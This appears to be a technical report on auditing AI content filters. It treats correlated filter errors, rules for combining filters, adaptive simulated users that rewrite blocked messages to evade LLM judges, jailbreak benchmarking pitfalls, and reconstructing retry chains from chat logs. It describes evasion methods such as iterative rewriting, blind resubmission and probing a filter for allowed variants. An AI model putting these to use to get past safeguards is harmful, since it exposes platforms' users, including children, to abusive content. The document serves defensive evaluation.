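The joint-miss rate of two filters equals the product of their miss rates only if their errors are independent. Assuming independence is the same mistake as treating all requests as equally easy.

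For a given violating message, let a be the probability that filter A allows it and b the probability that filter B does. Even if the two filters make their random errors independently, so that both allow this message with probability a × b, the joint-miss rate is the average of that product over all messages:

joint-miss rate = A's miss rate × B's miss rate + covariance of a and b

The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when messages that are hard for one filter tend to be hard for the other.

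The result comes from research on software reliability. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such versions fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally difficult. They compared this to tossing two coins under one of two conditions chosen at random. Each coin has a 40% chance of tails under the first condition and 60% under the second. Each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent.

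In their model, all the versions come from the same population, so a and b have the same distribution and the covariance is a variance, which can't be negative. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so the covariance can be negative.

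Experiments have confirmed that separate programs tend to fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the best-known experiment, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Still, systems that took the majority answer of three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the test with 48 programs written by AI. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 inputs expected if failures were independent.

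Suppose two filters each miss 55% of the hardest tenth of violations and 5% of the rest. Each has an overall miss rate of 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5%, or 10%. If their misses are independent within each group, the joint-miss rate is 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or 3.25%. This is more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall. Over 90% of the joint misses come from the hardest tenth.

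*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, measures this with a coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed rate of joint failures divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. Here the ratio is 3.25, although the correlation between the two filters' misses is only 0.25. A correlation that looks weak can therefore undo much of the expected benefit.

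If the filters had different weaknesses, the second would help much more. Suppose each misses 55% of its own hard tenth, the two tenths don't overlap, and each misses 5% of everything else. Each filter's miss rate is still 10%, but the joint-miss rate is 0.75%, lower than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming such a negative covariance in a real system, so an auditor has to measure it.

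### Measurements on filters

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint misses in filters that check an AI agent's actions before they run, such as a command that would delete a database. The test included 560 actions that the filters should have blocked. A set of keyword rules missed 13.4% of these and an LLM judge missed 10.5%. Both filters missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. But two LLM judges that each missed 10.5% jointly missed 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company.

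This suggests that pairing an LLM judge with a keyword rule can work better than pairing it with a second judge. But the rules were useful only where their patterns fitted the content. They missed 53% of a set of actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which the rules didn't target. Yang also tested the rules and judges on another team's collection of risky commands, and there the rules' errors overlapped considerably with the judges'. Nobody in the study adapted to the filters, so it doesn't show how well the combination would work against a user who did.

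Improving one filter also doesn't necessarily improve the system. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth. But when three LLM judges also checked the actions, the new rules didn't increase the number of violations stopped, because at least one judge already caught each of the additional violations they detected.

Testing the assembled system is safer than calculating its error rates from its parts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, combined seven safeguards around an open chatbot model. They calculated from the safeguards' separate results that the system would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. One difficulty is that the covariance formula applies only when both filters receive the same message, and some safeguards alter a message before passing it on.

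### Rules for combining filters

With two filters, an operator can block a message if either objects, or only if both do. The first rule reduces misses but adds false alarms, and the second does the opposite:

| | Block if either objects | Block only if both object |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Joint-miss rate | Sum of the miss rates − joint-miss rate |
| False alarm rate | Sum of the false alarm rates − joint false alarm rate | Joint false alarm rate |

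Suppose the two filters with the shared hard tenth each have a false alarm rate of 2%, and both wrongly block the same 0.5% of permitted messages. The next table gives the results when 1% of messages break the policy. The leak rates assume that each filter makes a fresh random decision on every attempt, with the miss probabilities above.

| System | Miss rate | Leak within 10 attempts | False alarm rate | Wrongful blocks per 10,000 messages |
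|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10% | 46% | 2% | 198 |
| Block if either objects | 3.25% | 12% | 3.5% | 347 |
| Block only if both object | 16.75% | 68% | 0.5% | 50 |

If the verdicts never changed on a retry, the leak rate within ten attempts would equal the miss rate in each row. So whether or not the verdicts are random, adding a second filter reduces leaks if either filter can block on its own, and increases them if both must object. A cascade that lets content through when one filter clears it follows the "both object" rule, even though the operator may think of the second filter as extra protection.

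Blocking a message when either of two filters objects stops about seven more violations per 10,000 first attempts than using one filter, but it also wrongly blocks about 149 more messages. This is worthwhile if a leaked violation does at least 22 times as much harm as a wrongful block. The rule stops fewer violations when both filters miss the same ones, but it also wrongly blocks fewer messages when both filters object to the same permitted ones.

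*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends a version of this rule when one kind of error does much more harm than the other. Its example is a payment service that can release, hold or block a transfer. The service applies the strictest verdict because holding a legitimate payment delays it by a day, while releasing a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. If a filter returns no verdict, that counts as a cautious verdict. If it counted as approval, occasional technical failures would let violations through at random, and a user who kept trying could benefit from those failures.

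In Yang's data, the two judges that shared many misses raised false alarms on 18 and 16 of 379 permitted actions. Blocking whenever either judge objected would have stopped between 18 and 34 permitted actions, or 4.7% to 9.0%, depending on how many false alarms overlapped. Sending doubtful cases to a person can reduce these false alarms, but only if someone reviews the cases. One judge in the study missed 1.4% of violations if a request for human review counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it did not.

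A majority vote is a compromise for three or more filters, but adding voters does not always help. Suppose every filter misses 55% of the hard tenth and 5% of the rest, with independent random errors on any given message. A majority of three misses 6.4% of violations, a majority of five 6.0% and a majority of seven 6.1%. Adding voters makes the majority miss fewer easy messages but more hard ones, because each filter misses hard messages more than half the time. The miss rate would eventually climb back toward 10%, the rate for a single filter. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their software examples, where seven versions gave the lowest failure rate and adding more made the system worse.

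## Testing filters against a simulated user who adapts

The leak rates above apply to users who retry without learning from the filter's verdicts. To measure what learning adds, an auditor needs a test in which each attempt depends on how the filter responded to the one before. People can play the user, but it is cheaper to use a language model as a simulated user that rewrites a blocked message and resubmits it.

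### What a fixed test set leaves out

The messages in a fixed test set don't change in response to the filter. An auditor can use them to measure how often the filter misses first attempts and, by resubmitting them, how often blind retries succeed. Some test sets include messages that people wrote to evade an earlier filter. These can be used to measure how well old evasions work on a new filter, but not how quickly a user would find new ones.

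*Learning from the Worst* (2020) describes how DynaHate, one of the datasets in the Twitch audit, was created. Annotators wrote messages to fool a classifier over several rounds, each with a new version of the classifier. The first version missed 64.6% of the hateful messages and the fourth missed 23.7%. Both the annotators and the classifier were changing, so the drop in the miss rate does not show how much the annotators learned. To measure that, an auditor has to keep the filter fixed while the user adapts.

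### Choices that change the result

An auditor first has to decide what the simulated user sees after each attempt, which could be the verdict alone, the verdict with a reason, or the filter's score. The simulated user should see what the product shows real users, because one that reads explanations they never receive may learn faster than they could.

The number of attempts allowed can affect which jailbreak method looks better. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two methods of getting a chatbot to answer harmful requests. The first method led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 responses per request and the second could draw only one. When both could draw up to five, the first trailed by 50 points. The second test also reduced the first method's separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain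 the whole reversal.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in an earlier study. That study reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another, but the first method had 392 attempts per request and the second had one. With 392 attempts, even a request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would get through 98% of the time.

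A rewritten message that gets past the filter counts as evasion only if the original broke the policy and the new version still does. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), by Morris, Lifland and colleagues, shows how much this requirement can matter. It examined programs that fool text classifiers by changing a few words. People did not, on average, agree that the changed texts kept their meaning. When Morris and colleagues tightened one program's requirements for meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

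Tests of chatbots also have to check what the reply says. Nguyen and colleagues found that one method succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a language model checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. Many of the replies merely restated the request. The requests need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "harmful" prompts about politics from an earlier study and found only one that would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if answered.

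To compare filters, an auditor should keep everything else the same: the starting messages, the policy text, the simulated user, the number of attempts and the model that scores success. Even then, the scoring model may make different errors on different filters. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the scoring model is 80% accurate on both. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the scoring model's errors are more often missed failures on one system and more often false alarms on the other.

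### EvoHarmBench

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) provides the most direct measurement of adaptive retries on content filters. The team collected 5,002 messages from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms, covering advertising, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Experts labelled what each message really meant, and the team grouped the messages into 229 clusters with similar meanings and forms of disguise.

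In each of twelve rounds, the simulated user rewrites every message in a cluster according to one shared plan and submits the rewrites to the filter, which returns a verdict and a reason for each. A scoring model compares each rewrite with the original and rates, from 0 to 1, how recognisable the harmful meaning still is. The simulated user then reads the verdicts, reasons and ratings and proposes a new plan, which replaces the old one only if it scores better. A rewrite counts as a success if the filter allows it and its meaning score is at least 0.5, so a rewrite that gets through because the harmful content was removed does not count.

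One model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, did all the rewriting, planning and scoring. The filters were LLM judges with the same policy prompts throughout. As a baseline, Jian and colleagues submitted the 5,002 original messages without rewriting them.

| LLM judge | Originals allowed | Success after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
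| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The simulated user's success rate rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off. Abusive messages were the hardest to get through, at 62.5% on average, and pornographic ones the easiest, at 91.7%. Ordinary training did not help much. Jian and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 5,000 labelled messages from a real platform, and the success rate against them stayed between 89% and 93%.

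The 80.3% appears to be the success rate of the best plan for each cluster. It is not a leak rate within twelve attempts, which would also count messages that got through only under a discarded plan. On the other hand, a cluster has about 22 messages on average, so the simulated user learned from roughly 260 verdicts over twelve rounds, each with a reason. One person retrying one message twelve times would see twelve verdicts, probably without reasons.

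### How far to trust the 80% figure

All the original messages had escaped a platform's moderation before users reported them, and Jian and colleagues kept only those that seemed disguised. The 38.4% miss rate is therefore probably higher than these judges' miss rate on ordinary violations. The 42-point rise measures the effect of rewriting already disguised messages, and the rise for plainly worded violations could be larger or smaller. The results may also not carry over to other languages, which offer different ways to disguise a message.

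The test contains no permitted messages, so an auditor has to measure the false alarm rate separately and report it beside any result of this kind.

The scoring model was also poor at detecting whether a rewrite kept its harmful meaning. Human reviewers checked 438 rewrites that the filters had allowed. They found harmful meaning in 84% of those that the scoring model had counted as successes, but also in 77% of those it had rejected. Jian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as conservative lower bounds, but this would follow only if the filters had allowed many of the rewrites that the scoring model rejected. If the reviewers' percentages hold for the seven leading models, the true average success rate could range from 67%, if the filters blocked every rewrite that did not count as a success, to about 82%, if they allowed them all.

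The choice of simulated user matters most. Jian and colleagues repeated the test against Gemini 3.1 Pro with other models in the adaptive roles:

| Model in the adaptive roles | Success against Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% |

The filter was the same each time. GPT-5.5 did badly mainly because, for 79.5% of the messages, it refused to write evasive text or wrote a harmless version or a warning instead. About 60% of its rewrites of the remaining messages succeeded. The new models also took over the scoring of meaning, so some of the difference may come from stricter or looser scoring.

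Gemini allowed 37.1% of the original messages without any rewriting. A user who relied on GPT-5.5 for rewriting would therefore have done much better by sending the original message, and one who relied on Qwen3-32B would have gained almost nothing. A realistic simulated user should be able to keep the original wording if the filter already allows it.

An adaptive success rate therefore depends on both the filter and the simulated user. A high rate shows that at least one automated process can often evade the filter, but a low rate may mean only that the simulated user was weak or unwilling. An auditor should therefore try several simulated users and report the highest rate along with the others. A rate that is consistent across runs can still depend on the choice of simulated user. When Jian and colleagues ran the test three times on 20 clusters for each of three small models, the standard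 deviation between runs was under one percentage point, while changing the simulated user moved the result by 61 points.

Simulated users may also behave unlike people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a customer-service agent with simulated and human customers. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Across levels of difficulty, the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with Americans differed by 15 points on average. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users were more uniform and cooperative, and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong. These studies concern honest customers, so they don't show whether a simulated evader does better or worse than a real one.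 Real evaders may give up after two attempts, or have knowledge of their community's language that a model lacks.

### Controls for chance, wording and feedback

Success in an adaptive test can come from verdicts that vary without any effort by the user, from skilled rewriting, or from learning from the verdicts. Measuring how much each contributes is more useful than counting every success as an inconsistency. In one sense every success is one, because the filter blocked one version of a message and allowed another with the same meaning, but counting them all would make the claim that inconsistency causes evasion true by definition.

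Comparing the original messages with the final rewrites, as EvoHarmBench does, can't answer this, because the simulated user gets new wording, more attempts and feedback all at once. An auditor can add these one at a time. Suppose a filter has blocked 1,000 violating messages, and the auditor makes ten further attempts with each message under each of four conditions. The results might look like this:

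| Condition | Messages that get through at least once |
|---|---|
| Identical resubmission | 8% |
| Random rewording, with no attempt to evade | 15% |
| Rewriting to evade, with verdicts withheld | 24% |
| Rewriting to evade, with verdicts shown | 35% |

Random changes in the filter's verdicts account for 8 points, and its sensitivity to wording adds 7. Skill at rewriting, which can exploit the filter's consistent errors, adds 9. Seeing the verdicts adds the remaining 11. An auditor who ran only the last condition would have attributed all 35 points to adaptation. In every condition, reviewers have to confirm that the successful messages still break the policy.

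Resending an identical request can often get past a model's refusals. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, and none succeeded on the first attempt. When they sent each request 100 times, half succeeded at least once, according to the stricter of two scoring methods. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unchanged prompts to the same model 50 times each, with its randomness set very high, and 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised methods reached 88% with a similar number of attempts, though a different model scored the results. Some of the 160 prompts were not really harmful, so the 83% overstates evasion, but the comparison still suggests that much of the specialised methods' apparent success came from repetition.

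Random rewording can also change a filter's rating. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model paraphrase chatbot replies without trying to evade anything, then tested the paraphrases on six open safety classifiers. Of the replies a classifier had confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase rated safe, depending on the classifier. Of those confidently rated safe, under 1% had a paraphrase rated unsafe. The higher figures probably rest on few replies, since several are round numbers such as 50% and 75%. Replies with more paraphrases also have more chances for a rating to change.

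When the auditor withholds verdicts, the simulated user should make the same number of attempts, since it can't know when to stop. It should also get a neutral message after each attempt, so that the two conditions differ only in the information it receives.

To test whether contradictions between filters help users, the auditor has to run all four conditions on each filter alone and on the combined system. If the contradictions help, showing the simulated user the verdicts should increase its success more against the combined system than against a single filter with the same miss rate on first attempts. Hu and colleagues compared chatbots that filtered only replies with ones that filtered both requests and replies. Filtering both exposed users to fewer harmful replies, while filtering only replies left more turns with a useful answer. But the test messages were fixed, so the results don't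 show what an adaptive user would gain from either design.

EvoHarmBench offers a partial test of this kind. Jian and colleagues took rewrites developed against one of three leading models and sent them unchanged to the other two. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% against the model they were developed on. The new targets had allowed only 32% to 37% of the messages before they were rewritten, so much of what the simulated user learned seems to concern weaknesses that the models share. Making the models agree more often would not remove those weaknesses.

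A second filter could still help. Of the rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, 76.6% got past it and 50.3% got past Claude Sonnet 4.6. If either model could block a message, between 27% and 50% of these rewrites would have got through, depending on how much the two sets of successes overlapped. A simulated user that could see the pair's combined verdicts would probably have done better.

### Small samples

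Adaptive tests need many queries per message, so researchers may be tempted to test few messages. Li and colleagues ran an automated search against JEV, the commercial judge that returns only probabilities, and against GPT-6 Astra. For each judge, they took the 50 blocked requests closest to its threshold and allowed up to eight queries on each. The search succeeded on 5 requests against JEV and 11 against GPT-6 Astra.

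GPT-6 Astra looks more than twice as easy to evade as the other judge, but Li and colleagues say the 12-point gap could be chance. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 26 points, and a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six if the two judges were equally easy to evade.

In that test, the search could see each judge's probabilities. When it could see only the judge's action, it succeeded on 4 requests against JEV and 14 against GPT-6 Astra, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in fifty. This doesn't show that JEV is harder to evade in general, because the search drew mostly on material that already worked against LLM judges. Seeing the probabilities did not clearly raise the success rate against either judge, although successful searches against JEV needed a median of four queries with the probabilities and six without.

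Chance could also explain some evasions of GPT-6 Astra, since its verdicts flip more often than JEV's and verdicts on requests near a threshold are the most likely to flip. If each of the 50 requests had a 2% chance of passing on any unchanged attempt, about seven would get through within eight attempts. Li and colleagues resubmitted each request only twice, so they could not measure how many would pass by chance during the search.

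If the true success rates were 10% and 22%, an auditor would need about 145 requests per judge for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. EvoHarmBench's 5,002 messages provide less evidence than 5,002 independent ones would, because messages in the same cluster share a rewriting plan and tend to succeed or fail together. An auditor should therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling the 229 clusters rather than individual messages.

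## Finding repeated attempts in the logs of real users

Simulated users keep trying because the auditor has programmed them to, so an auditor has to study a service's logs to learn how often real people try again after a block and how often they succeed. A log typically lists each message with its time, account, conversation and verdict, but it doesn't mark which messages are retries. The auditor has to reconstruct the retry chains, the series of similar messages that one user sends after a block. Each choice the auditor makes in doing this can lead them to miss real retries or count unrelated messages as retries.

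### Building retry chains

Suppose one person sends four versions of a violating request in an evening, using two accounts:

| Time | Account | Conversation | Text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | A | 1 | First version | Block |
| 20:02 | A | 1 | Unchanged | Block |
| 20:06 | A | 2 | Reworded | Block |
| 20:50 | B | 3 | Same as at 20:06 | Allow |

An auditor who looks for retries only within a conversation will find one failed retry, a separate blocked request, and a first attempt that got through. Linking all the messages from each account shows that the separate request was a second failed retry, but the last message still looks like a successful first attempt. Only an auditor who also links the two accounts, and allows at least 44 minutes between attempts, will see that the request got through on the fourth try. Incomplete linking therefore hides successful retries and inflates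 the miss rate on first attempts.

Linking messages to people is difficult because one person may have several accounts and several people may share one. Logs released for research may not identify accounts at all. WildChat, a public dataset of 4.8 million conversations with ChatGPT, contains scrambled IP addresses instead of account identifiers, and a person's address can change when they switch networks. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat to study how people revise their requests for stories. It merged addresses that sent very similar prompts into one "inferred user".

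Merging users who sent the same prompt recovers the retries of people who changed networks, but it also combines strangers who copied the prompt from a forum. It also makes counting retries partly circular, because two strangers who each sent a popular prompt once become one user who sent it twice. The auditor should therefore report results with and without merged users.

The next choice is how similar two messages must be to be grouped together. Deshmukh and colleagues compared the three-word sequences near the start of each prompt. They divided the number of sequences that two prompts shared by the number that appeared in either, a measure called Jaccard similarity, and linked prompts that scored at least 0.5. Two 20-word messages that differ in one word in the middle score 15/21, or 0.71. If they differ in three well-separated words, they score 9/27, or 0.33, and are not linked. Two 100-word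 messages with the same three differences would score 0.83. This method can therefore miss short, lightly reworded retries.

The method can also link too many prompts. Deshmukh and colleagues grouped any prompts connected by a series of links, so the first and last prompts in a group may have little in common.

Comparing messages by meaning finds more reworded retries but also flags innocent messages. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, built a detector for people who try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions over several messages. They warn that similarity alone can flag people who ask for clarification, rewrite a text or follow up on a topic. Their detector therefore passes groups of similar queries to a second model, which classifies the pattern of links between them. Its false alarm rate on ordinary multi-turn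 conversations was still between 1.3% and 3.4%.

Whatever the method, people should check a sample of the links. In the WildChat study, two annotators checked 50 pairs of prompts from the same group and 50 pairs from different groups, and agreed with the grouping every time. But the pairs from different groups were chosen at random, and two random prompts are almost never versions of the same request, so this was a weak test for missed retries. Pairs that score just above and just below the threshold would be a harder test.

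The auditor also has to choose a time window for grouping attempts. A short window misses people who try again hours later, but a long one includes people who send the same request every day out of habit. Another choice is whether the window starts at the first block or restarts with each message, since a 30-minute window that restarts each time can produce a chain that lasts all day. No single window is right, so the auditor should try several and see how much the results change.

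The auditor has to decide which earlier message each retry belongs to. The simplest rule is to link it to the message just before it. Deshmukh and colleagues instead linked each prompt to the most similar earlier one, which produces a branching tree. For example, a filter might block a request, allow an edited version, and then receive the original again. Linking by time would match the last message to the allowed version, so it would not count as a retry after a block, whereas linking by similarity would match it to the blocked original.

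Searching across conversations mattered most in WildChat. Of the prompts that the study linked to an earlier version, 94.2% were in a different conversation from that version. Searching only within single conversations would have missed nearly all of these revisions.

### Allowing for ordinary repetition

People also repeat prompts when nothing has blocked them. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that users of one image-generation platform submitted 356,368 prompts in October 2023. Only 213,779 were distinct, so 40% of submissions repeated another prompt from that month. Users have a good reason to resend a prompt, because an image generator usually produces a different picture each time. An auditor who counted every repeat as a retry would therefore find a lot of apparent evasion even on a platform with no filter.

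Deshmukh and colleagues allowed for this by comparing story prompts that followed a refusal with those that followed an ordinary reply, using the safety model WildGuard to identify refusals. The chatbots refused about 23% of sensitive prompts (those with sexual or similarly explicit content) and 1.9% of the others. Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal were resends of the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed an ordinary reply. They compared each user's behaviour in the two situations, so the gap is not just due to a few people who resend everything.

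If people would have resent their prompts 8% of the time anyway, refusals account for a little over half of the resends that followed them. This estimate is rough because users may care more about refused requests, and a causal claim would need something closer to a natural experiment. The 17% is a share of the prompts that came after a refusal, not of all refusals, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. It also doesn't count reworded retries as resends.

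For the average user, about 36% of resends after a refusal were not refused again. Among users who had tried resending both in the same conversation and in a new one, 28% of resends in a new conversation were not refused again, compared with 7% in the same conversation. Both figures can be lower than 36% because they cover only this smaller group of users.

These are the most direct field data on blind retries in this area, and they suggest that sending the same text again often works. However, the 36% is not a flip rate, because the input or the model may have changed between attempts. Within a conversation, a chatbot usually receives the earlier messages too, including its own refusal, which may make it more likely to refuse again. The user may also have switched models. The 36% is not a leak rate either, because an escape means only that WildGuard did not label the new reply a refusal,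 and that reply may have broken no policy. The figure also pools all resends, so it can't show how the success rate changes from one attempt to the next.

Two other results from the study are reasons not to treat long chains as evidence of evasion. Among people who wrote both kinds of story, groups of explicit prompts were 1.78 times as large as groups of other prompts. They were still 1.54 times as large when only groups without refusals were compared, so interest in the subject accounted for much of the persistence. And of the groups that contained a prompt written to override the chatbot's restrictions, 83% opened with one, so most of these users were not reacting to an earlier refusal in the same group.

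The results may not hold for other services. WildChat's users had agreed to have their chats published in return for free access, and Deshmukh and colleagues suspect that the service attracted people who had technical skills or wanted to hide their identity when sending forbidden prompts. The chatbots ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

### Blocked messages on Roblox

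Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, replaces blocked words or whole messages in its live chat with hash marks, so users can immediately see what the filter has blocked. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues recorded the chat window on public servers of four popular games during 2024 and 2025. They used text-recognition software to extract 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked at least part of 88,273 of these messages, or 4.3%.

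To find unsafe messages that Roblox had not stopped, two annotators labelled 2,000 blocks of 50 consecutive messages. They judged 287 of the 1,967 English-language blocks unsafe. The team used these labels to choose a language model to search the rest. The chosen model missed 29% of the unsafe blocks, and fewer than a third of the blocks it flagged were unsafe, so people reviewed a sample of what it flagged. This process showed that many kinds of unsafe message got through, but it can't measure Roblox's miss rate.

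To study evasion, the team read 12,612 messages from 94 users who each had at least seven masked messages. They chose users from different games and with different shares of masked messages. Many of these users responded to masking by changing the message and trying again. Some probed the filter, trying several variants of a blocked term in turn to find one it would allow. One user remarked on the masking between attempts. This is good evidence that some people notice a filter's decisions and adapt to them, which are two of the claims needed to show that inconsistency leads to evasion.

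The researchers chose users whom the filter had blocked often, and stopped reading when further users revealed no new kinds of evasion. This method is suited to listing kinds of evasion, but it doesn't show how common they are. The researchers also saw only the masked version of each blocked message, so they often couldn't tell whether the original had broken the rules or how closely the retry matched it. Roblox could check this in its own records.

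A small number of users accounted for most of the masked messages. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that persistent offenders can keep evading the filter, and recommend closer monitoring of people whom it blocks repeatedly. But some of these users may have more masked messages partly because they send more messages. At the average rate, someone who sent 500 messages would have about 22 masked. Before calling such users persistent offenders, an auditor should check whether the filter masked a higher percentage of their messages than average, and how many of the blocks were correct.

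The team's data cleaning also affects what the study can show about retries. Because a message stays on screen for many frames of video, the team deleted texts that were more than 85% similar to another, which would also have removed many messages that players resent unchanged. To correct for misread usernames, the team merged names that were more than 90% similar. Two 12-character names that differ in one character are 92% similar by the measure the team used to compare texts, so the study may have treated some pairs of players as one. If one player's message was blocked and the other player then sent a message, that could look like a retry.

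Missing messages also break chains. In a test, the software recovered about 92% of messages. If it misses messages at random, it will recover a complete five-message chain only about 65% of the time.

### Separating circumvention from innocent rewording

Where violations are rare, most retries may come from people whom the filter wrongly blocked. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how ordinary users persist. Thirty-six undergraduates donated their full ChatGPT histories, 10,536 messages in total. Because each history came from a known account, the researchers didn't have to guess which messages came from the same person.

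When ChatGPT refused a request, some students reworded it and others left. One student asked for an answer to a job-interview question and got a reply that ChatGPT had no personal qualifications. The student reworded the question and soon got a usable answer. Another student insulted ChatGPT after a refusal and ended the conversation. In a log, the first student's messages would look much like a successful evasion, with a refusal, a changed request and then an answer. But most of these refusals were about ChatGPT's abilities, so the study can't show how people react when a content filter wrongly flags their request as breaking a rule.

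The study's 42 categories included separate ones for revising a prompt, expressing frustration and ChatGPT stating a limitation. Each message could have only one label, so a message that both complained and tried again counted as one or the other. An auditor should allow both labels, since a complaint about the filter can help show why someone is retrying. A language model did most of the labelling, and its agreement with people was lowest for ChatGPT's own behaviour, the category that includes refusals, with a kappa of 0.75 compared with 0.91 for the best category.

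For retry chains, reviewers could use four labels:

| Label | The blocked message | The later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Broke the policy | Still break it, apparently to get past the filter |
| Compliance | Broke the policy | No longer break it |
| Innocent rewording | Was permitted | Are permitted too |
| Unclear | Reviewers disagree or lack context | Reviewers disagree, can't judge the purpose, or see another pattern |

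Reviewers should first judge each message against the policy, again without seeing the filter's verdict, and then read the whole chain to judge the user's purpose. Someone who repeats a violating request may not know about the rule, so reviewers should label the purpose "unclear" unless something in the chain suggests they do. They should record the outcome separately, so that they don't label a chain "circumvention" merely because its last message got through.

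An "unclear" label lets reviewers report a range, whereas forcing them to choose between guilty and innocent would produce a single figure that looks far more certain. Suppose reviewers label 200 chains and find 50 of circumvention, 20 of compliance, 90 of innocent rewording and 40 that are unclear. Circumvention then makes up between 25% and 45% of chains. Suppose also that a violating message got through in 15 of the 50 circumvention chains, a success rate of 30%, and in 10 of the 40 unclear chains. The true success rate could be as low as 15/80, or 19%, if the 30 unclear chains where nothing got through were circumvention and the other 10 were not. It could be as high as 25/60, or 42%, if only those other 10 were circumvention.

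### Sampling whole chains and users

An auditor who can't label every chain should randomly sample whole chains, or randomly sample users and include all their messages. Randomly sampling individual messages can capture part of a chain and miss the rest. A 1% sample of messages would include both messages of a two-message chain only one time in 10,000.

Finding the rest of the chain for each sampled message solves that problem but overrepresents long chains, because they have more messages to sample. Suppose a log contains 900 chains of two messages and 100 chains of 20. Only 10% of the chains are long, but they contain 2,000 of the 3,800 messages, so 53% of sampled messages would lead to a long chain. The auditor can correct for this by weighting each chain by one divided by its length.

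Sampling chains can still give a few people too much influence. In WildChat, the median inferred user had one group of related story prompts, but one inferred user had 5,560, or 23% of all the groups in the study. The merging may have combined many people into that one "user". In several analyses, Deshmukh and colleagues sampled one group per user to limit this effect. There was a similar imbalance on the image platform, where the 39% of users who never repeated a prompt contributed only 3% of all prompts.

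The auditor can weight each user equally to measure what happens to a typical person who retries, or weight each chain equally to measure how much gets past the filter in total. A handful of people may be responsible for most of that total. In either case, the auditor should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole users.

### Error rates for users

A filter that wrongly blocks few messages can still wrongly block many users. If it blocks 1% of permitted messages, independently each time, about 63% of innocent users who send 100 messages will be blocked at least once (1 − 0.99^100). A service that treated every blocked user as a suspect would therefore suspect most of these users.

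False alarms are rarely independent, though. If a tenth of users each had a 10% chance of a wrongful block per message and other users had none, the rate per message would still be 1%, but only about 10% of users would ever be affected. The auditor therefore has to measure the rate per user directly.

A service can reduce false suspicion by waiting until a user has been blocked several times before flagging them. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of innocent messages, and these errors are independent, only 8% of innocent users would have three or more blocks in 100 messages, and 0.3% would have five or more. But a fixed threshold is unfair to people who write a lot, since 97% of innocent users would reach five blocks within 1,000 messages. The service should count blocks within a limited period or adjust for how much each person writes.

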